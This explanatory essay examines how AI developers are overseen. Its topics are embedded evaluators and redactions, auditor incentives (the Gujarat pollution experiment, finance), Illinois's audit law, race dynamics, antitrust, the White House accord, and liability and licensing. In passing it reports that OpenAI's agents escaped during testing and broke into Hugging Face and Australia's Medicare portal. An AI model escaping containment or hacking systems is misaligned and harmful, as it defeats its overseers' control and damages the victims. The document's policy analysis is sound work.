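### What the redactions hid

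Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

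Anthropic's reason has some merit. If it has found a better way to use AI in research, publishing the details might make every developer faster, which is the danger METR was investigating. The details are also valuable trade secrets, so a company that cared only about its lead over OpenAI would redact the same passages and give the same explanation. Outsiders can't tell which motive was at work. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, told Krywko that she expects redaction to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

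How much damage the redactions do depends on the kind of evidence they remove. Readers could reasonably take METR's word for a simple count, such as the number of chips Anthropic uses. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Readers most need to see this kind of evidence for themselves, because two careful people could look at the same material and one could conclude 1.3 and the other 3. With the evidence redacted, the public learns only what METR's staff concluded.

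Cotra wrote in September that anyone who read METR's Hugging Face report carefully could interpret it about as well as she could. That isn't true of the November assessment, because other scientists can't check its reasoning. The public can learn from it only that a well-informed outsider is worried, and roughly how worried.

A second group of outsiders with access to the full evidence could reduce this problem. If it worked independently and reached the same estimate, readers would have more reason to trust that estimate, and Anthropic would not have to publish any secrets. A neutral person could also decide disputed redactions. At present, the company decides, and an evaluator who disagrees can at most object publicly.

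### Findings without authority

None of these evaluators can stop a release, pause a training run or order a company to fix anything. They have less power than the supervisors whom bank regulators station inside banks, to whom Amodei compared them. Those supervisors work for a government that can impose penalties, and a bank can't remove them. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it.

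Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant would usually have to withdraw from auditing someone she had lived with or dated. Apollo Research recuses staff with a financial interest in the company under evaluation, but friendships are harder to regulate. The field is small, and the people who understand frontier models best have often worked with those who build them.

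Embedding auditors in companies could make this worse. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who get a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks start to think of the staff as friends. But he also says that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless as none. Companies and evaluators could ease this conflict by rotating the auditors, though each new one would need time to learn how the company works.

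Chiodo adds that an audit team has to match the development team role for role, since it can't properly audit a job that none of its members understands. By that standard, two and a half people are very few for a company of Anthropic's size, and METR is now taking on work with OpenAI as well. An evaluator with so few staff has to choose a few questions and leave the rest to the company.

Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Influence is the hardest of these for an evaluator to change, but OpenAI's agreement with Transluce begins to address this. Transluce can take disputes about access and redactions directly to the Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive its unredacted report. The committee has depended on OpenAI for information, but Transluce can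 now tell it things that management might have left out. However, Transluce's six weeks will not end until mid-January 2027, and the published terms don't require OpenAI to delay releasing a new model until then.

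## Who should choose and pay the auditor?

METR and Transluce take no payment for their work inside AI companies, but a few unpaid nonprofits could not audit every large developer every year, so someone will have to pay for audits. In most industries, the audited company both chooses and pays the auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that even unpaid assessors may soften their criticism because developers decide who gets access to the next model.

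### Why leniency pays

Suppose a developer pays an audit firm $1 million for this year's audit and would normally keep it for another five years at the same fee. If the firm reports a serious fault, there is a 50 percent chance that the developer will replace it, so reporting the fault costs the firm an average of $2.5 million in lost fees. The firm could instead falsely approve the developer's safety work. If outsiders expose 2 percent of false approvals, and exposure costs the firm $20 million in fines and lost clients, a false approval costs it an average of $0.4 million, which is $2.1 million less than reporting the fault.

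Even honest auditors can be influenced by being chosen and paid by the company they audit. Max Bazerman and colleagues argued in 1997 that it is psychologically impossible for auditors to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

Random assignment stops the developer from replacing the firm. But if the developer still pays the firm, it might withhold half the fee after a bad report. The firm would then lose $0.5 million by reporting honestly, slightly more than the expected penalty for lying. A central fund that pays a fee set in advance removes this threat. Without random assignment, central payment achieves little, because the developer could still pick a more agreeable firm the next year.

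Repeating some audits raises the expected penalty for a false approval. If a second team repeats one audit in five and always recognises a false approval, the expected penalty is at least $4 million, and honesty is more profitable for the auditor even when the developer hires the auditor.

| Arrangement | Expected cost of an adverse report | Expected penalty for false approval | Does leniency pay? |
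|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays | $2.5 million | $0.4 million | Yes |
| Developer chooses, central fund pays | $2.5 million | $0.4 million | Yes |
| Random assignment, developer pays | $0.5 million | $0.4 million | Yes, barely |
| Random assignment, central fund pays | Nothing | $0.4 million | No |
| Developer chooses and pays, with repeat checks | $2.5 million | At least $4 million | No |

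These sums leave out the cost of doing the work. If an honest audit costs $0.6 million more in staff time than a rubber stamp, a firm with a guaranteed fee and no repeat checks would do better to skip the work and risk the $0.4 million. Repeat checks also fall short unless the penalty is heavy. If exposure cost only $5 million, checking one audit in five would make the expected penalty about $1 million, and a firm that feared losing its client would be lenient again.

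### The experiment in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested all of these changes together with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, Gujarat's most polluting factories had been required to hire private auditors to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the regulator. An audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who cheated. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

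The sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, about half of them came under a reformed system, in which the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool. Engineers from technical colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the more accurate auditors also earned more. The other plants continued to hire their own auditors.

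Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, an air pollutant, but repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. The reform cut false reports of compliance by 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting better auditors.

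The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives as 28 percent. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance. Accurate audits probably had the most effect on the dirtiest plants because the regulator was most likely to act against them. It rarely took drastic action against plants slightly over a limit, but when a reading was more than ten times too high, it threatened closure or ordered the power cut off in over 70 percent of cases.

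Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each part of the reform contributed. Auditors reported noticeably higher pollution as soon as the accuracy bonuses began, but that comparison was over time, not randomised. This matters because Gujarat adopted only part of the package, introducing random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that the on-site repeat checks had still not started four years later, and that two other states that studied the reform changed nothing. Without those checks, an auditor in Gujarat can again take the fee and make up the readings.

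### From factory chimneys to AI models

A second engineer can check a pollution audit by measuring the same pollutant at the same outlet a few days later, but AI auditors have no common measure. Brundage and colleagues report that assessors use different scoring rules and different ideas of what counts as a dangerous ability, so their results are hard to compare. METR's estimates of Anthropic's speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the analysis. If two AI auditors disagreed, a regulator could not easily tell whether one had been lenient or had judged the evidence differently. A bonus for accuracy might therefore reward auditors for guessing what the checker would say.

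Much of an AI audit, though, is factual checking, such as whether the company ran the tests it promised, whether the model on sale is the one it tested, and whether staff reported every escaped agent. A second team could check all of this from the records. The Gujarat result therefore applies much better to audits of what a company did than to judgements of how dangerous its models are. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors write down in advance what they will measure and what would count as a failure, which would let a second team check more of the work.

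The small size of the AI auditing industry is a separate difficulty. Between 34 and 42 audit firms worked in the Gujarat study each year. A lottery among three or four specialist AI evaluators would have a fairly predictable result, and the winner might already be working for a rival developer. An AI auditor also needs time to learn a company's systems, and Duflo and colleagues say that in complicated settings it may be better to assign auditors for longer than a year.

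The $20 million penalty may also be unrealistic, since a nonprofit with a few dozen staff probably could not pay it. Brundage and colleagues fear that auditors facing lawsuits far out of proportion to their fees would turn down the riskiest systems, which most need an audit. Losing the right to work as an auditor is a more practical threat, if some body can revoke that right.

### Credit ratings and company accounts

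Campaigners for AI audits often point to accountancy. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, for instance, Transparency Coalition expects AI auditors to act like financial accounting firms. Finance's long record of paid auditing is not entirely encouraging.

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) tested whether it matters who pays them. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued bonds, but Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. During those years, Standard & Poor's gave the same bonds lower ratings than Moody's did. The gap disappeared once Standard & Poor's also charged issuers.

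Issuers were still paying for ratings in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. The official US inquiry found that 83 percent of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 later lost that rating. Some of this was honest error about house prices, which many people with no fees at stake also made. But Duflo and colleagues cite a study of one agency, where the team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business, and the gap between them predicted later downgrades.

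Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million the year before for auditing the company and $27 million for other work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and made independent directors responsible for hiring them. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can fine or ban them. A levy funds the PCAOB, but each company still picks and pays its own auditor. Three former heads of the SEC had argued for making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

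The inspections seem to have helped. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign auditors of US-listed companies, including auditors in countries that refused to let PCAOB inspectors in. Auditors the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its controls. Countries differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment, but it suggests that repeat inspections can improve audits even when the client pays.

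The reform also shrank the supply of auditors. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2011) counted more than 600 small audit firms that left the market after the Act, and found that they tended to be worse than the firms that stayed. Accountancy had enough other firms to absorb the loss, but AI auditing has so few that a much smaller loss would leave developers with nobody to hire.

Inspections did not solve the problem either. In 2023, the PCAOB found that in 46 percent of the audits it reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion, although inspectors deliberately pick risky audits. The accounting firm KPMG recruited PCAOB staff who helped it obtain secret lists of the audits due for inspection, and it paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Anyone who designs repeat checks for AI will have to keep which audits will be checked secret from a small community where people often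 change jobs.

### Illinois's yearly audit

Illinois is the first American state to require audits of AI developers. Starting in 2028, its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire a third party every year to check whether they comply with the law's rules on safety frameworks and reports. The developer must let the auditor see everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, and the lead auditor must sign the audit report.

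An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Illinois does not license auditors, so the developer is the first to judge who is competent. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, but the law does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a consulting contract counts. The audit must follow generally accepted standards, which hardly exist yet for frontier AI.

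The developer may not make any payment depend on the result, but this does not remove the conflict of interest. The audit firm gets this year's fee whatever it writes and still risks losing the next five years' fees, which total $2.5 million in the worked example. The law sets no limit on how long one firm may serve, and the penalties that Morrison Foerster lists fall on developers, not on auditors who approve them falsely. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report, so officials may also be unable to test the auditor's reasoning.

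Even an honest audit would check only whether the company followed the rules, including a safety framework the company wrote itself, so a developer with a weak framework could pass easily. A yearly audit may also come long after a release. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) makes a similar complaint about the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, arguing that oversight begins too late unless companies keep records as events happen and someone truly independent verifies them.

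Developers will have auditors before 2028 in any case. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI companies have agreed under the White House accord to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) rightly asks who will audit these auditors, though she runs a firm that sells such audits and would gain from rules that favour established firms.

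### Other ways to choose and pay

A government could approve private verifiers and make developers use one of them. In 2019, Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed a version of this in which the government would license private regulators and withdraw the licence from any that failed to meet the government's goals. Licensing makes false approval riskier for the verifier, which would lose every client at once if it lost its licence. But developers who can choose among approved verifiers may still choose the most lenient. Europe regulates medical devices through private bodies that governments authorise and manufacturers pay. One of them, TÜV Rheinland, certified the quality system of the French company PIP, which was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

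A public institute has no client to lose. Britain's AI Security Institute is the strongest example. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues reported that it had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its American counterpart had far fewer resources. But public institutes have to compete with developers' salaries, and their staff may hope to work for a developer later. Ministers who want AI companies to invest in their country may not welcome a damning report.

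A levy would let developers fund audits jointly while somebody else chose the auditors. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $44 billion a year in 2026, so even a levy of 0.1 percent on Anthropic alone would raise $44 million a year, enough for about 40 audits at $1 million each. But whoever runs the fund could still choose badly. An industry body, for example, could pick undemanding auditors for every developer. Insurers could also pay for audits. They have good reason to want an accurate estimate of risk, but only for losses up to the policy limit. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any one of these models, because there is so little evidence on how they perform.

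Miles Brundage and his co-authors propose four assurance levels, which indicate how far readers can trust an audit. Brundage leads AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, and several co-authors work for organisations that would carry out the audits.

- **Level 1** takes a few weeks and costs perhaps $300,000 to $600,000. Auditors test one system from outside and take most of the company's statements on trust.
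- **Level 2** takes months and costs $1 million or more. Auditors interview staff, read records of decisions and repeat some of the company's own tests. They can catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but probably not determined concealment.
- **Level 3** lasts for years, and auditors may examine anything in the company.
- **Level 4** is meant to expose deliberate deception, such as a hidden training run, reliably enough to support a treaty between rival countries.

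Levels 3 and 4 might cost several million dollars a year, and neither was feasible in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the leading developers. They insist on payment from someone other than the developer only from level 3 upwards. The audits that companies can buy today are therefore the least thorough, and they also give auditors the most incentive to please the developer to win the next contract. Level 2 requires auditors to spread their income across clients, but this is hard in such a small industry. Other professions often consider a firm too dependent on a client once that client provides 10 or 15 percent of its fees, and an auditor with six equal clients gets 17 percent from each.

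| Design | Likely cost | Main risk of capture | Skilled staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois's yearly audit | Roughly $300,000 to over $1 million per audit, if it resembles level 1 or 2; the developer pays | The auditor wants next year's contract | Any firm that can show competence, so supply could grow fast but unevenly |
| Government-approved verifiers | The audit fee plus the cost of approving and inspecting verifiers | Verifiers compete for clients by being lenient | Fewer firms, because some would fail the test or not apply |
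| Public institute | Taxpayers pay; £66 million a year in Britain | Political pressure, and staff who want jobs at developers | Over 100 technical staff in Britain, far fewer in the United States |
| Levy-funded pool | The same audits plus administration; developers pay jointly | Developers influence whoever runs the fund | The same people at first, though steady income could attract more |
| Assurance levels 3 and 4 | Several million dollars a year | Auditors grow close to the staff over a long engagement | Too few people, and some of the methods do not exist |

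Every design draws on the same small group of people. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist nonprofits and public institutes employed only a few hundred people on frontier AI safety assessment, with 21 to 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. Many other experts own shares in the companies that need auditing. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the developer they audit, but let other team members keep disclosed shares. They would also train academics to do part of the work, which seems more likely to succeed than waiting for engineers to leave much higher-paying jobs.

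Illinois could still combine several of these ideas before its audits begin. It already charges developers a share of the responsible agency's administrative costs, so it could collect audit fees the same way. Legislators would have to let the agency choose the auditors, see the unredacted reports, and use them to repeat some of the auditors' work.

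## Can one company hold back while its rivals do not?

Even after a thorough, honest audit, the company still has to decide whether to act on the findings. If the auditor finds that a new model needs two more months of testing, the company can wait, but its rivals may use those months to take its customers.

### The race as a game

Game theorists study such choices with a payoff table. Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to take care or rush, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives their hypothetical profits in billions of dollars, with A's first.

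| | B takes care | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B takes care, A earns $4 billion by rushing and $3 billion by taking care. If B rushes, A earns $2 billion by rushing and $1 billion by taking care. Rushing earns A an extra $1 billion whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both rush and earn $2 billion each, although each would have earned $3 billion if both had taken care. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it explains how the developers who told Harari that they would like to slow down could be sincere and still carry on.

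The result depends on the numbers. If rushing brought an expected loss of more than $1 billion, through accidents, lawsuits or customers who prefer a careful supplier, each company would do better by being careful, whatever its rival did.

The advantage of being first may also be smaller than in the table. If a company earned 2.5 instead of 4 by rushing past a careful rival, it would prefer to take care as long as it expected the rival to. Each company would then mainly need good evidence of what the other was doing, which outside evaluators could help provide. With the original payoffs, such evidence would make no difference, because A would rush even if it were certain that B was careful.

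In a third case, two companies that both rushed would probably cause a ruinous accident, and each would expect to lose 5. If its rival was determined to rush, a company would do better to wait and earn 1. But it would still gain by rushing if its rival was careful, so each company would have a reason to convince the other that it would never slow down.

Companies also compete repeatedly. Suppose B takes care until A rushes, then rushes in every later round. If A rushes, it gains $1 billion now but loses $1 billion in each later round, so it does better to take care if the chance of another round is always above one half. This works only if B can see what A is doing. It also fails if a single model could put its owner permanently ahead, which seems more plausible now that AI is speeding up AI research.

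Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation more likely. Four correspond to the profits in the table: a larger gain when both take care, a smaller loss from being careful alone, a smaller gain from rushing alone, and a worse result when both rush. The fifth is trust that the other company will cooperate. More information about rivals does not always help. In a 2013 model of an AI race, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found that teams may take greater risks when they know how far along they and their rivals are, because a team has more reason to neglect safety when it knows the race is close.

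### Amodei's two essays

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly tried to change this competition. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that democratic governments and industry together govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek safety agreements with China while keeping its controls on technology exports.

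A company can take only the first step alone, and Anthropic committed to that step without waiting for anyone. Sam Altman made the same promise that day, but OpenAI has so far delivered less through its agreements with evaluators.

Other responses to the essay were mixed. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. Those talks began before the essay, after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed such a body in July. Mark Zuckerberg kept Meta out of the calls for a slowdown. According to *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026), President Donald Trump warned that developers who slowed down could face prosecution and regulatory action.

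OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model in late September over safety concerns, and Altman said the next day that pacing its progress included "sometimes not training a model". But Austin also quotes him as saying that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits.

In his second essay, published in November, Amodei admits that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, but argues that a "Race to the Top" can counteract it. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks her to tell the companies she turned down why. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. In the table's terms, a company that rushes then loses some of its best candidates.

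Altman's quick promise on evaluators supports this account. OpenAI's weaker agreements show its limits, since a company can win back recruits by matching a rival's announcement without adopting the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates name a practice just to please Anthropic. His larger objection is that Anthropic has to stay near the front to influence other companies, and staying there pushes them to develop AI faster. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field. He also says the approach works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading, which makes staying in front harder to justify.

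The November essay proposes legislation based on five principles. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also control the pace of frontier development and set a speed limit to stop full recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one with less and less human work.

Anthropic says it has taken first steps towards all five without waiting for a law. It has let evaluators in and delayed its newest model by six weeks. Under its safety framework, longer delays depend on its lead and its rivals' safeguards. Amodei rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but Anthropic itself would make that judgement. The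 company has therefore shown that it will accept a limited loss to set an example, but it has not promised to keep accepting losses while a careless rival takes its customers. The table suggests why few companies would do so.

### Would an agreement to slow down be legal?

Companies in a prisoner's dilemma could escape it by signing a contract that penalized any company that rushed. American antitrust law is an obstacle, because it forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade, and a joint decision to delay products looks like such an agreement.

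The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on September 18. The subscribers argue that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. They may struggle to prove it, because the Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough without signs of an actual agreement. If Anthropic decides by itself to wait six weeks, it has made no agreement, but a promise to delay if every rival does the same comes closer to an illegal one.

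Good intentions are a weak defence under antitrust law. In 1978, American engineers defended their rule against competing on price by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy, dangerous work. The US Supreme Court ruled that they could not justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself was harmful. Competitors may usually work together on technical standards, so AI developers could probably share methods for testing models, but a pact on release dates would be much riskier legally.

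Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. *AI & Antitrust*, published by the US Chamber of Commerce in November 2026, reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered a question about a formal exemption opposed one, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

In 1969, the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using an agreement on pollution research to delay cleaner engines, and the companies settled. Rivals who meet to discuss safety can agree to do less safety work. AI companies might also want a slowdown for commercial reasons, since they could spend less on computing and charge more for existing models. But private plaintiffs can win triple damages in antitrust cases, so a developer that fears a lawsuit may avoid even a useful conversation about a shared danger.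 Guidance that listed permitted subjects, such as test methods and incident reports, would remove much of that fear without allowing companies to form a cartel.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

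1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. Companies should also make sure that models don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

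Under the accord, an outsider does the audit and a committee of the company's board receives the report. This fits both the news reports, which say that the accord calls for outside auditors, and Görgen, who writes that it hands the audits to the companies' own boards. Zuckerberg, who controls most of the votes that elect Meta's board, said that the companies' boards would "independently review the reports that come from the auditors".

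No public authority receives the reports, and the accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding". House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that break it but didn't say what they would be. *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump also suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the enterprise. He later named a task force. Stan reports that the six companies have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

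A company that ignored the accord might still face legal action under older laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can treat a broken public promise as deception, and investors can sue over false statements. Either kind of case would require a definite promise that the company broke, and a promise of "robust internal controls" is vague.

The accord's supporters value its flexibility. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but says it leaves other questions open. The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes its terms more critically as "press ahead, project optimism and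 police yourselves".

If AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, the accord changes very little, because a company that rushes faces no penalty. It could do more if the main problem is that developers don't trust one another, since they would all have outside auditors at about the same time. But developers would need to see one another's audit findings, and under the accord those go only to each company's own board.

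The accord also endorses regular meetings at which the companies set safety standards. Austin calls this something like a soft antitrust waiver, but it is fragile. The morning after the signing, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson revealed that his agency was investigating several signatories over possible harm to consumers, and Trump soon appointed him to the new task force. The government could allow meetings it approves of and still prosecute the companies for a slowdown it opposes. The president's approval also cannot stop private plaintiffs, such as the chatbot subscribers, from suing, because only Congress can change the antitrust statutes.

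### Rules that bind every developer

Unlike a pact between rivals, a law can make rushing expensive or impossible for all of them at once, and complying with it isn't collusion.

| Rule | What changes for a company that rushes | What the rule needs |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | It pays for the harm after an accident | Victims who can prove the cause, and a company rich enough to pay |
| Compulsory insurance | It pays higher premiums before any accident | Insurers who can tell careful developers from careless ones and can cover a large loss |
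| Licensing or pre-release review | It cannot sell the model until a reviewer approves it | Quick, expert reviewers, and tests that reveal the danger |
| Public regulator | Officials are more likely to catch it and can order it to stop | Access to records, enough staff, and independence from politicians and industry |

AI companies already face liability. Görgen reports that a legal advocacy group has sued OpenAI under California's anti-hacking law over the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei argues in the November essay, as quoted by Mowshowitz, that developers should pay when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying AI regulations should not protect them from lawsuits.

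Even if competition made every AI developer less careful, a court would not necessarily excuse one because its rivals were equally careless. In 1932, an American appeals court found the owners of two tugboats at fault for not equipping them with working radios, which hardly any tugs had but which would have warned the crews of a storm. The judge, Learned Hand, wrote that a whole industry could lag behind what prudence requires.

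Liability is weakest against catastrophes. The $50 billion developer described earlier runs a 1 percent risk of a $1 trillion disaster, but lawsuits add at most $0.5 billion to its expected costs. In the payoff table, rushing earns it an extra $1 billion, so it still rushes. Amodei and Mowshowitz agree that liability is necessary but cannot ensure safety by itself.

Compulsory insurance could close this gap. If the law made the developer carry $200 billion of cover, an insurer that judged the risk correctly would charge it at least $2 billion more for rushing, which is more than it would gain by rushing. The developer would also pay before any accident, when it could still change its plans.

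But insurers set prices from past losses, and no AI catastrophe has happened. They might also refuse to offer $200 billion of cover at any price. American nuclear power offers a partial model. Each operator must buy about $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that, all operators must contribute to a fund, which brings the total cover to roughly $16 billion. This gives every operator a financial reason to worry about the most careless one. A similar fund for AI would make one company's rushing a cost to all developers instead of an advantage for that company. The fund would still fall far short of covering a trillion-dollar loss, though, and with only a few large developers, each would owe a great deal.

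If licensing makes both companies wait 30 days for a review, neither can win the other's customers by skipping it. The United States has come close to such a system. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government could see leading models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

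A review before release cannot prevent accidents during testing, which is when OpenAI's agents escaped. Amodei's proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement goes further because it would apply while a company is still developing a model. But it would be harder to enforce, since officials would have to measure how much of the research was done by AI, and METR's attempt to measure something similar at Anthropic produced a wide range of estimates.

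Foreign developers are a problem for any national licence because it doesn't bind them. Trump portrays AI as a race with China in which second place counts for nothing, and a rule that binds only American companies leaves Chinese ones free to rush. Amodei replies that the United States can restrain China in other ways, such as controls on chip exports, and that its lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. His reply holds only while the lead lasts, and he may be overestimating it. But it is a reason to use the lead for safety instead of only trying to enlarge it.

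A public regulator could license and inspect companies and stop a dangerous project. The three largest developers are instead building their own organisation, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would coordinate testing before release and incident reporting. Görgen expects it to start by early 2027. It is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices American stockbrokers. Austin objects that this arrangement works only because a federal agency, the SEC, supervises the private body, whereas no public agency would supervise the AI organisation.

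Her point also fits the nuclear industry. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators created an institute to inspect one another's plants. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees credits it with large improvements. The operators knew that one more accident could close the whole industry, and the institute could turn to the federal regulator if a plant refused to cooperate. AI developers may come to share the operators' fear of being shut down, but they have no equivalent regulator to back up such an institute.

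### Can the state correct itself?

All four rules depend on public institutions, which make mistakes too. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Abeba Birhane and colleagues apply this concern to AI in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), which maps how companies interfere with the rules meant to restrain them and how governments let them.

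Critics can point to recent events. According to Görgen, Amodei took suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks to the Senate majority leader the day before the accord. The developers' new standards body would help decide how companies report incidents, although OpenAI left the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal off its own list. Even without lobbying, regulators may be lenient if they believe their country must win the contest with others. Austin quotes an FTC official who said of that contest, "We need to win this SI race absolutely".

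A government can also be as secretive as a company. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information on its framework for testing AI models. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials found a real danger in Anthropic's models in June, or whether it was tests or bargaining that persuaded them to give way in July. They also cannot check the officials' decisions for errors.

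Rules can entrench the largest companies. A $1 million audit would cost Anthropic about 0.002 percent of its annual revenue, but it would cost a start-up with $10 million in revenue 10 percent. A company in Anthropic's position might therefore support strict rules partly because its smaller rivals could not afford to comply.

The last objection, that regulation would hurt smaller companies, has the clearest answer, because a law can exempt them. The main duties of the three state laws do not apply to developers with less than $500 million in revenue. For a company at that threshold, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2 percent of revenue. Lawfare notes that Amodei repeatedly stresses sparing young companies that do not work at the frontier. A limit on the pace of the most advanced models might even help smaller rivals by slowing the leader while they caught up. A licence that took years and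 many lawyers to obtain would hurt them, so the effect on smaller companies depends more on a rule's design than on its strictness.

Capture is harder to prevent, but it is a reason to avoid relying on a single regulator. A company that has won over one federal agency still has to face state attorneys general, the European Commission, and judges and juries in liability cases, so it matters whether a federal law overrides state ones. Amodei says a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and Mowshowitz would let it override state rules on frontier models only in the narrowest cases. Companies object that 50 sets of rules would be costly to follow. That is a fair complaint about reporting forms and deadlines, which a federal law could standardise while leaving states free to investigate and sue.

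Voters provide another check. Austin cites a poll in which 86 percent of Americans said they would support independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. Such broad support gives politicians a reason to resist the industry, but only if AI safety affects how people vote.

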